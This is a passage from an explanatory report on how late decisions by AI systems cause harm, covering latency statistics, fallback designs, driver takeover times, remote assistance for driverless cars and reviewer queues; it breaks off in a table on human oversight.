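In Doom, a slightly late decision usually makes the result slightly worse. Shin and colleagues also simulated a factory conveyor with a strict deadline. Each part passes a camera and reaches a gate 400 ms later. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes, even if it is defective. They set a penalty of 100 for each defective part passed and 20 for each good part rejected. They then delayed the decisions of an exact script and a neural network.

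| Added delay | Cost per part, script | Cost per part, network | Network's late decisions, four tests at once | Network's late decisions, one test at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0% | not tested |
| 340 ms | 0.03 | 1.37 | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| 360 ms | 0.03 | 1.83 | 13.1% | 0.4% |
| 380 ms | 0.03 | 7.52 | 100% | not tested |
| 400 ms | 7.52 | 7.52 | 100% | not tested |

The network's costs come from the runs with four tests at once. Without added delay, it cost more than the script only because it made worse decisions and let 11.2% of defective parts through. From 400 ms on, every decision was late and every part passed, so both cost the same and better training would have made no difference. All the network's decisions were already late at 380 ms because its computing time and the simulator's rounding to steps of 20 ms used up the remaining time.

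Its late decisions at 340 and 360 ms were mostly caused by the way it was tested. To save time, the researchers had planned to run four tests at once on the same computer. With four running, the network typically responded in 3.7 ms, but the slowest 1% of responses took at least 67 ms. When they ran one test at a time, the 67 ms figure fell to about 4 ms, and almost all decisions arrived on time.

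The problem was even worse in parallel tests of Doom. With three games running at once on the first computer, about 83% of steps passed without a new decision. The script that waited for the network hit with only 53 to 58% of its shots, although the researchers had expected 86 to 89% based on earlier runs. They had also assigned each game its own processor cores, so they can't tell whether that or running the games in parallel caused the problem.

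Stopping the conveyor during each decision hid the delay but didn't remove it. With 600 ms of added delay, the network's cost per part hardly changed, but the line handled 60 parts a minute instead of 250.

### How many trials are enough?

A test without a single miss may seem to prove that a system is punctual, but it can only show that misses are probably rare. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

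(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Even a miss rate of 1 in a million may be too high. A controller that makes ten decisions a second would then miss a deadline about every 28 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in a million, engineers would have to run the controller for about 83 hours without a miss. If they saw one miss in *n* decisions, the upper limit on the rate would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need over 50% more decisions to show the same thing.

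The trials also have to be independent, and often they are not. Shin and colleagues started Doom with 200 different random seeds, the numbers that are supposed to make each game different, but got only 103 distinct games, one of which came up 98 times. If a system had missed no deadlines, counting all 200 games would suggest an upper limit on its miss rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, but counting only the distinct games gives 3/103, or 2.9%.

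Deadline misses also tend to cluster, so three million decisions on a quiet weekend are weak evidence of how a system will perform on a busy Monday. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test under many conditions, including the worst they expect.

### What to report

A score for punctuality means little without the conditions behind it. An evaluation should state:

- **Where timing starts and ends.** Barazandeh and colleagues found that about 99% of direct answers met a 2.1 s deadline when timing began as the request was sent. In another run, where timing began as soon as the measurement was available, only 3.5% did, mainly because the researchers' software spaced out its requests. Timing should end when the action takes effect.
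- **The load and the hardware.** This includes how many other requests the system was handling and whether several tests shared a computer.
- **The tail latency as well as the average.** In the conveyor simulation, the script was late for 30% of parts when its delay varied between 310 and 410 ms, although the average was only 360 ms.
- **How misses cluster.** The longest run of misses matters for any machine that can survive one late command but not several in a row.
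- **The fallback.** The evaluation should score what the system did after each miss, using the fallback it will have in real use.
- **The harm per miss.** This should be the average harm in the cases where the system was actually late. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are late, and a late answer would do 10 units of harm in an average case but 50 in a difficult one. If only difficult cases make the system late, the expected harm is 0.5 units per decision, five times what the average case would suggest.

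## Why are AI models late, and how can a system still act on time?

The neural network that played Doom typically needed about 2 ms per decision, whereas GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 s per response in RealtimeBench. The difference is partly due to size. A small vision network also does the same amount of work for every image, while a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and nobody knows beforehand how many tokens it will generate.

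### Where the delay comes from

A language model first reads its whole input and then generates tokens in sequence. Measurements in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) confirm that the time to the first token depends on the length of the input, and that each later token takes about the same time. The inference time is therefore roughly:

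inference time = *t*₁ + (*n* − 1) × *t*₂

Here *t*₁ is the time to the first token, *t*₂ the time for each later token, and *n* the number of tokens. If *t*₁ is 200 ms and *t*₂ is 20 ms, an answer of 40 tokens takes about 1 s and an answer of 400 tokens about 8.2 s.

Designers can measure *t*₁ and *t*₂, but *n* varies even for the same question. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) explains that the model picks each token partly at random and stops only when it picks a special end marker. For *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), researchers ran each prompt 16 times. Answer lengths typically differed from the prompt's median by 11.5 to 18.2%, depending on the model and task, and a few answers were often much longer than the rest. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found large variation in both reasoning tasks and ordinary conversation.

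Output length also varies from question to question. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, the most erratic reasoning models had a standard deviation in output length of 70 to 80% of their average, even among questions of similar difficulty. Buyers can therefore misjudge a model's total response time if they look only at its speed per token. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that, of two older models, QwQ-32B generated each token faster than Qwen2.5-72B but took longer overall because it reasoned at greater length.

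Other users also cause delay. When Qwen3-8B received 56 requests at once instead of 8, hardly any of its answers with reasoning were on time. Even the wait for the first token can vary widely. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reports tests of three small models with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. The median wait was 0.09 to 0.75 seconds, depending on the model, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 6 to 8.7 seconds.

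Running a model on a distant server adds network delay. Running it locally avoids that, but other programs using the same chip may slow it down. In a test reported in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026), the slowest 1% of a vision network's answers took 165 ms or more on a computer's main processor under heavy load, although the answers hardly changed. An attacker can also craft inputs that make a model compute for longer.

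### Worst-case execution time

To guarantee a hard deadline, engineers need to know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on particular hardware. They can measure many runs, but might never see the slowest one, so they often add a margin of about 20%, mostly out of habit. Alternatively, they can analyse every path through the program together with the processor's timing. This gives a safe upper limit, but it may be far above any time that occurs in practice, especially when several processor cores share memory.

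A fixed-size network suits this kind of analysis because it performs the same operations in the same order for every image, so only the hardware's timing varies. In a reasoning model, the number of steps also varies with the input and with chance.

Limiting the number of tokens does bound how long a model takes, at least on hardware it doesn't share. With the timings above, a model limited to 4,000 tokens finishes within about 80 s. That is too late if the deadline is 2 s away, and the model may reach the limit before it has given an answer. A limit of 90 tokens would meet the deadline but might leave too few tokens for the reasoning.

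*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to coach a human driver. The paper reports 300 runs for each of three versions of Llama 3 and uses each version's longest time as its deadline. The deadlines were 186 ms for the smallest version, 250 ms for the middle one and 613 ms for the largest. But by the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs show only that probably no more than 1% of runs will be slower, and only if conditions stay the same. A coach that called the model once a second could still be late about once every 100 s. The program therefore also has a deadline handler, which is code that runs if the model takes too long.

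### Making the model faster

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, sped up Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that reasons in words before it plans a path. On a powerful workstation, they cut its inference time from 717 to 151 ms by finding a different shortcut for each stage:

| Stage | Before | After | Main shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the camera images | 87 ms | 12 ms | Process only the newest frame and reuse results for the previous three |
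| Read the images and instructions into the language model | 165 ms | 47 ms | Reuse earlier results here too |
| Reason in words | 272 ms | 45 ms | Let a small model draft eight tokens at once for the large model to check |
| Plan the path | 193 ms | 47 ms | Skip four of the eight steps that refine the path |

They also made the software issue fewer separate instructions to the chip and stored many of the model's numbers at lower precision. Reasoning was the slowest stage, even though it produced only about 16 tokens, because the original model had to generate them one at a time.

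At 50 km/h, a car travels 10 m in the 717 ms the original model takes, and 2.1 m in the 151 ms the faster version takes. The original would be too slow for the car that has 450 ms to start braking for a van. The faster version leaves about 300 ms for the cameras, the other software and the brakes. But on the Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to build into a vehicle, the faster version still took 944 ms, down from 3.8 s for the original.

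The shortcuts had little effect on accuracy. When the model produced six paths, the best one was on average 0.84 m from the path the human driver took, compared with 0.77 m without them. When it produced only one, the error fell slightly. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, but the rate at which the car pointed the wrong way for its lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The simulation covered only 100 scenes, so differences this small could be due to chance.

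Faster inference makes late answers rarer but does not guarantee that every answer arrives on time. The speed of the reasoning stage depends on how many of the small model's drafted tokens the large model accepts at a time, 5.6 on average. In an unusual scene, the small model might draft worse text, which would slow the reasoning just when the car needed a quick answer.

Software can also adjust the amount of work while the model is running. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (2025) describes a language model that runs partly on a device and partly on a server. At each token, the software checks whether sending the data would exceed the time limit, and if so, it compresses the data further or cuts the computation short. This makes the answer more likely to arrive in time, but the answer may be worse when the network is slow.

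### A fast controller with a slower planner

Some parts of a decision are more urgent than others. An instruction such as "turn left at the next junction" stays valid for many seconds, while the position of the car ahead changes constantly. Some designs, like SWIFT, therefore use a slow part to interpret the scene and a fast part to control the vehicle.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, tried this in the CARLA driving simulator. They started with LMDrive, an existing model that was too slow to compute a command for every 50 ms step, so it computed one every second step and repeated it at the next. The new design keeps LMDrive's large language model but updates its representation of the scene only every 200 ms. A network about a twentieth of the size combines that representation with the latest camera image to issue a new command at every step. During training,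 the researchers gave the small network information of varying age so that it learned to work with an outdated view of the scene.

To separate the effect of the new network from the effect of fresh commands, they also ran the new network at LMDrive's slower rate:

| | LMDrive, repeating commands | New network, repeating commands | New network, fresh commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of each route completed | 37% | 82% | 94% |
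| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Overall driving score (0 to 100) | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |

Most of the improvement in route completion came from the new network, but fresh commands also helped, and they cut red-light violations by a third. However, the new design collided with other vehicles 11.2 times per km, compared with 3.2 for LMDrive. It reached traffic that LMDrive never got to, and it had not learned to handle it safely. The overall score, which subtracts penalties for such mistakes, therefore rose only a little.

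The test also left out some of the delay the new design would face on a road. The design's models needed about 32 ms per step, but the complete step typically took 58 ms. That was more than the 50 ms available, so the simulator waited for the step to finish.

Older information may do more harm when the scene changes quickly. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per step from 117 to 37 ms by reusing earlier scene understanding. Even when that understanding was 1 s old, the average error of the planned path rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 m. But this error was measured on recorded drives, where a bad plan cannot lead to a worse situation. The average can also hide large errors in rare moments, such as when a police officer steps into the road and starts directing traffic.

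### Algorithms that always have an answer ready

An interruptible algorithm, or anytime algorithm, finds a usable answer quickly and uses any remaining time to improve it. Suppose a delivery robot meets a blocked corridor. Its planner finds a 90 m detour after 50 ms, a 70 m detour after 200 ms, and the shortest detour, 62 m, after 1 s. If the robot has to move after 300 ms, it takes the 70 m detour. A planner that reports only the shortest route would still have no route at that point.

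The planner replaces its stored answer only when it finds a better one, so the answer never gets worse by the planner's own measure. This requires a way to measure how good an answer is, and the planner spends some time on answers it later discards. The stored answer can also become outdated. If someone parks a trolley in the 70 m detour while the planner is still searching, the 90 m detour may now be the better choice.

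A language model usually has no answer to give halfway through its reasoning. One workaround is to cut off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and force an answer. Another, called AgileThinker, has a second process turn the unfinished reasoning into actions. Schneider and colleagues tested both in Snake and Frogger, on tasks that the models had not practised. Forced answers earned 61% of the available reward on average, and AgileThinker earned 18%. The comparison is biased towards forced answers, because only the model giving them had trained under time pressure.

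### Training for time pressure

Schneider and colleagues also developed a training method that lets the model decide how long to reason. It has three parts:

- The game keeps running during training, so the model loses reward if it reasons for too long.
- The software inserts new observations into the model's reasoning as they arrive, so that the model can change its mind before it acts.
- Training starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens between game updates, and gradually speeds up.

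Each part helped. On Snake tasks with only 50 tokens between updates, a model trained with the game paused earned 2% of the available reward. Training with the game running raised this to 55%, the inserted observations raised it to 60%, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 85%.

The researchers divided the failures into two kinds. In an error of logic, the model makes a bad move, such as steering the frog into a car. In an error of inaction, a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. The table shows how games ended in a version of Frogger in which the frog had to cross the road and return:

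| Training | Tokens between updates | Errors of inaction | Errors of logic | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game paused | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Game paused | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced answers | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Forced answers | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| New method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| New method | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

Forcing an answer eliminated errors of inaction, but at the faster pace it led to errors of logic instead. The new method still led to some errors of both kinds, but it won far more games.

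It isn't clear how well this would work outside games. The method requires controlling the speed of the environment, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road, and the researchers tested only one small model.

Pan and colleagues left the models unchanged and used the slow one to write instructions for the fast one. Their method, TORSI, works in rounds:

1. The fast model, Jev, plays the games with the clock running, and the software records its failures.
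2. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, goes back to saved moments from those games and tries out other moves with the clock paused.
3. It writes general rules, such as releasing Mario's jump button before trying to jump again.
4. Jev tries out the draft rules at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
5. The software adopts the rules for a game only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

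After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100, with gains in all six games. GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games, so its slowness did no harm. The practice seems to have been essential, since rules that GPT-6.1-sol wrote after only reading about the failures did not raise the average. The final check also mattered in Mario, where the second round's rules cut the score on the separate tasks from 32.49 to 22.38, so the software kept the first round's rules.

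The same rules helped three other models on average, but lowered the Tetris score of one, StartLux 27B, from 33.12 to 24.08. The method also needs situations it can replay. A factory could simulate them, but an operator can't rerun a real accident to see whether another command would have been better. And rules written in advance may not cover an event that never came up in practice.

### A timer and a simple backup

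None of these remedies guarantees an answer by the deadline. A design called Simplex keeps the system safe even if the AI model is late. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its use in flight control and spacecraft. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them.

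Suppose an AI model steers a warehouse cart at 2 m/s, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 m/s². The monitor checks the situation every 0.1 s.

1. A sensor detects a pallet 3 m ahead, and the AI model starts to plan a way round it.
2. The monitor works out how long it can wait. The cart needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m to stop. It travels another 0.2 m before the brakes respond and up to 0.2 m between two checks, so the backup has to take over 1.4 m from the pallet. The cart gets there in 0.8 s, and the monitor sets a timer for that long.
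3. If a plan arrives in time, the monitor checks that it rests on recent data and that the backup could still stop the cart at every point along the new path.
4. If the plan passes, the cart follows it and the monitor keeps checking.
5. If the plan fails or the timer runs out, the backup brakes. The AI model gets control back only when the cart is safe and a fresh plan has passed the check.

The timer follows the same rule as Stankovic and Ramamritham's fallback, which must start at *D* − *C*. In the third step, the monitor can also block a wrong answer that arrives on time, which a timer alone can't do.

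Engineers then need worst-case execution times only for the timer, the monitor and the backup. But those parts need guaranteed computing time, so they should not compete with the AI model for a busy chip. They also need reliable information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a learned component can share the same faults, and favours backups that use different methods or sensors. In Tempe, a monitor that relied on the main software's predictions would also have placed the woman outside the car's path until it was nearly too late.

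This design can make the cart too cautious. In a narrow aisle, something is almost always within 1.4 m, so the cart would hardly move. The backup also needs a safe action that it can always carry out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do everything the main controller can, but it does have to maintain or restore safety. For some machines, it is hard to find any action that does so everywhere.

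### Choosing the fallback

Four common fallbacks are to stop, to hold the last command, to reject whatever the system was judging, and to let it pass. Each is harmless in some settings and dangerous in others:

| Fallback | A setting where it is usually harmless | A setting where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm with a person nearby | A car in a motorway lane |
| Hold the last command | A balancing machine that misses one period | A car that reaches a bend |
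| Reject | A broker's check on a new order | A fire exit that waits for face recognition before it unlocks |
| Pass | A spam filter that delivers unchecked mail | An inspection line for brake parts |

Holding is a choice that is easy to overlook, because systems do it by default. The car in Tempe effectively held its course for a second while the software checked the hazard.

Where the harm of each error is known, designers can calculate which fallback is better. On Shin and colleagues' simulated conveyor, the penalties were 100 for passing a defective part and 20 for rejecting a good one. If a share *q* of the late parts is defective, the average penalty per late part is 100*q* for passing them all and 20(1 − *q*) for rejecting them all. Rejecting is better only if *q* is more than 1/6, or about 17%. About 7.5% of all parts were defective. If the late parts were defective at the same rate,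 the average penalty would be 7.5 for passing and 18.5 for rejecting. But if defective parts take longer to judge, they make up a larger share of the late ones, and rejecting could become the better choice.

The best fallback can also change from moment to moment, for example when a straight road turns into a bend. The system may not have time to choose a fallback after the main model fails, so it needs to keep a suitable one ready at all times.

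### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, its fallback should bring it to a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. This reduces the risk of a crash but does not eliminate it. Depending on what still works, the car may stop in its lane, pull over to the hard shoulder or drive on to a car park.

A safer stopping place usually takes longer to reach. A car at 100 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², stops in its lane after about 9 s and 130 m. To reach the shoulder, it also has to find a gap and change lanes, which requires working cameras and a working planner. Pulling over therefore has to start earlier, and it may be impossible if the failure has disabled the cameras or planner. A designer can rank the options so that the car pulls over if it can and brakes in its lane otherwise.

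A stopped car also creates a new deadline for everyone behind it. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 m to stop. Drivers usually have that much room on a long straight road by day, but a car stopped just past a bend could cause a serious crash.

Many cars may also stop at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer said in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions. Police reported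 no injuries and suspected a system failure.

Nothing published so far shows that late answers caused the failure, but a late answer from a shared server could have the same effect on every car that depends on it. Traffic can usually get round one stopped car on a city street, but 100 cars stopping within minutes can block the roads that police and recovery crews need to reach them. A test with a single car would not reveal this problem. Similarly, no trading firm in the flash crash could have predicted from its own automatic pause what would happen when many firms paused together.

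## Can a person respond in time?

When no automatic fallback is safe enough, designers often rely on a person, such as a driver who takes the wheel or a remote assistant who answers queries from a robotaxi. That person must also respond by a deadline, and people usually need much more time than a computer.

### The time budget

Before a person can prevent harm, the system has to detect the problem and alert them. They then have to look, understand what is happening, choose an action and carry it out, and the machine needs time to respond. All these steps have to be finished before harm becomes unavoidable.

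Suppose a car is driving itself at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) while the person in the driver's seat watches a film. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane 168 m ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop, so it has to start braking within the next 112 m, which it will cover in 4.0 s.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises that the lorry is not moving | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
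| The car sounds an alert | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| The driver looks up | 0.7 s | 1.5 s |
| The driver works out what is wrong | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| The driver decides to brake and not to swerve | 0.7 s | 3.7 s |
| The driver's foot reaches the pedal and the brakes take hold | 0.8 s | 4.5 s |

None of these steps looks slow, but the brakes take hold half a second too late, and the car hits the lorry at about 50 km/h. Software that recognised the lorry instantly would have saved just enough time to avoid the crash. A more robust remedy is to have the car slow down while the driver responds. If it had started braking gently, at 2 m/s², when it sounded the alert, the same driver would have stopped about 25 m short of the lorry.

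The operator in the Tempe crash had even less chance to respond, because the software sounded an alert only 0.2 s before impact.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the dangerous event, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Takeover time averaged 2.72 s, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

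The longest of these takeover times came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how long people choose to take. It averaged 2.25 s in urgent situations and 3.95 s in non-urgent ones.

Other conditions also made a large difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a phone or another device | +1.3 s |
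| The driver's eyes are closed | +1.2 s |
| The alert uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.4 s |
| The driver has already taken over once in the experiment | −1.0 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from only a few studies. The last row suggests that experiments can overstate how quickly drivers respond. Someone who gets one alert a year on the road has much less recent practice than a participant who gets several in an afternoon.

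Martens and Zhang (2020) also warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could be much slower than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. Times varied more in conditions with longer averages, so the situations that slow people down also make them less predictable.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a newer review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of 1.14 s for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. These drivers were much faster than those in the simulators, perhaps because test drivers are trained to watch the road and expect to intervene.

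### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others count it from the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns by more than 2° or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because putting one's hands on the wheel is partly a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

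Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. Experiments commonly give distracted drivers 7 s to take over, but one study in the review found that their awareness of the traffic was still low with that much time. Drivers in that study took over after 2.9 s on average when they had 7 s, and after 2.1 s when they had only 5 s. A quick takeover can be a sign of pressure, and the review reports that drivers with little time tend to overreact.

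*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also found a difference between fast and slow responses. Drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look at the road and press the takeover switch. But awareness explained little more about slower, conscious responses once the researchers had accounted for another measure of the driver's state. A prompt press of the switch is therefore only weak evidence that the driver is ready.

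Liang and colleagues recommend that cars predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They compared the time limits recommended in ten studies with how long drivers in those studies took. The limits ranged from 7 to 15 s and averaged about 8.7 s. Drivers took 2.65 s on average, which left a buffer of 6.00 s. Much longer limits could backfire, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

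### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads. When such a system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 s after the signal unless there is a severe failure.

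Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, and slightly more than the 8.7 s from the review. But it is less than the 15 s that one 2024 study recommended, so it may be too short for some drivers to regain a full understanding of the traffic.

However, the car doesn't necessarily crash if the driver needs longer. The system has to keep driving safely during the ten seconds and then bring the car to a stop by itself. If it can do both, a late response from the driver is not a safety failure, because the default outcome is not harmful.

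The rule would be dangerous if the car depended on the driver in an emergency. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 m in ten seconds. If a load falls off a lorry 100 m ahead, the car reaches it in less than 3 s, and a driver watching a film has little chance of responding well. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for emergency braking and other manoeuvres to avoid a collision.

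The regulation also requires the car's screens to stop showing films and other entertainment as soon as the car prompts the driver to take over, but this doesn't help if the driver is using a phone.

Newer rules cover cars that need no driver. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice about the draft gives participating countries six months to object, until at least late January 2027. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it.

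### Remote assistants

A driverless car may have nobody on board who can take over, but it can ask a remote assistant for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long messages take to travel between their vehicles and these assistants. The table shows the answers published in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
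|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | none published |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | none published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | none published | none published |

The senator's staff consider some of these delays risky and cite research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. But they acknowledge that no research or federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance, where a person only gives advice.

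The figures are also hard to compare. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians, for example, but no tail latency.

Network delay is only part of the time it takes to get an assistant's answer. The request may have to wait until someone is free, and the assistant then has to look at the scene, understand the question and answer it. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds". If that means 5 s, the 0.3 s spent sending messages to a US centre and back is 6% of the total, so even a network with no delay would save very little.

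### Who makes the decision?

The companies reply that such delays don't endanger anyone, because the assistant only advises the vehicle, which makes its own driving decisions. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that a driverless truck should remain safe even if no assistant answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo says that its cars keep driving while they wait for an answer, and that they resolve most of their questions before an assistant replies. Zoox argues that its robotaxis would not follow advice based on old images if that advice conflicted with what their sensors detect.

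If these descriptions are accurate, a late answer is normally a service failure. The car may block a lane for a while, but nobody relies on the assistant to prevent a collision. The senator's staff object that this assumes the vehicle can always find a safe place to stop without help.

Tesla is a partial exception because its assistants can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 16 km/h. At that speed, a car moves about 2.2 m in 500 ms, enough to hit someone who steps in front of it. Tesla's software requires the car to be stationary before an assistant takes over, and it checks the quality of the connection. The company has published no delay figures.

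### The school bus in Austin

One incident casts doubt on the assurance that vehicles will reject bad advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

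The answer was wrong, but there is no evidence it was late. The car was standing still and could have waited longer. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no figures for the delay, and investigators have not yet determined the cause. The senator's staff ask whether the assistant saw outdated images. That is possible, but the car had stopped for the bus before the request for help, so images half a second old would probably have shown the signals too.

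A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and refuse to drive into an obstacle. It is much harder for the car to check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure, and a faster network would not solve that problem.

Wrong advice may not explain other cases. In November, the US road safety regulator began examining whether a software update had fixed a defect that could make Waymo cars pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

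### How queues cause delay

A person who responds quickly to one request can still be late when many requests arrive. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 s on average to check a decision by an AI system, and 100 decisions arrive every hour. Checking them takes 50 minutes, so the reviewer seems to have time to spare. But under the standard model of a single queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the average time from a decision's arrival to its return is:

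average time = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

The reviewer can handle 120 cases an hour, so the result is 1/(120 − 100) of an hour, or 3 minutes. Waiting accounts for 2.5 minutes of this. Cases arrive at random, so several may come at once, and the reviewer can't use an earlier quiet minute to get ahead on them.

The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast:

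| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to return a case | Slowest 1 in 100 take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A 10% increase in load, from 100 to 110 cases an hour, doubles the average delay. A three-minute delay would hardly matter for a sepsis alert but would be far too long for a car that has to brake.

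The model assumes that one reviewer works without breaks and takes cases in order of arrival. It also assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take less than 30 s while a few take much longer. If every case took exactly 30 s, the average at 100 cases an hour would fall from 3 minutes to 1.75. If cases came in bursts, the average would rise. The reviewer could shorten the queue by reading less carefully, but that would make the review less useful.

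Reviewers can respond faster when they share a queue. Two reviewers with a shared queue that receives 200 cases an hour return a case in about 1.6 minutes on average, although each is as busy as the single reviewer who receives 100. Waymo's assistants work in a shared pool, with about 70 on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

A pool of assistants copes well with independent requests but not with a citywide problem that makes many cars request help at once. If 700 cars did so and each request took 30 s, 70 assistants would need 5 minutes to answer them all, even if every assistant could handle every type of request. Zoox tries to prevent such overloads by monitoring how busy its assistants are. If necessary, it calls in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

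Another option is to let urgent cases jump the queue. If 10 of the single reviewer's 100 cases an hour are urgent, they come back after about 57 s on average instead of 3 minutes, while the others take slightly longer. About 27 s of the 57 s is waiting, because the reviewer is usually in the middle of another case when an urgent one arrives. The system also has to recognise which cases are urgent, and any it misses wait with the rest.

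## What can human oversight mean when there is no time for review?

A reviewer who needs 30 s per case can't approve a braking command that is due in 450 ms, even if there is no queue. People can still oversee such a decision, but only beforehand, by deciding what the system may do, or afterwards, by checking what it did.

### Five arrangements

Suppose an AI system adjusts the pumps that give intensive-care patients a drug to raise their blood pressure. The hospital could supervise it in five ways:

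| Arrangement | When a person decides | Fastest decision it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
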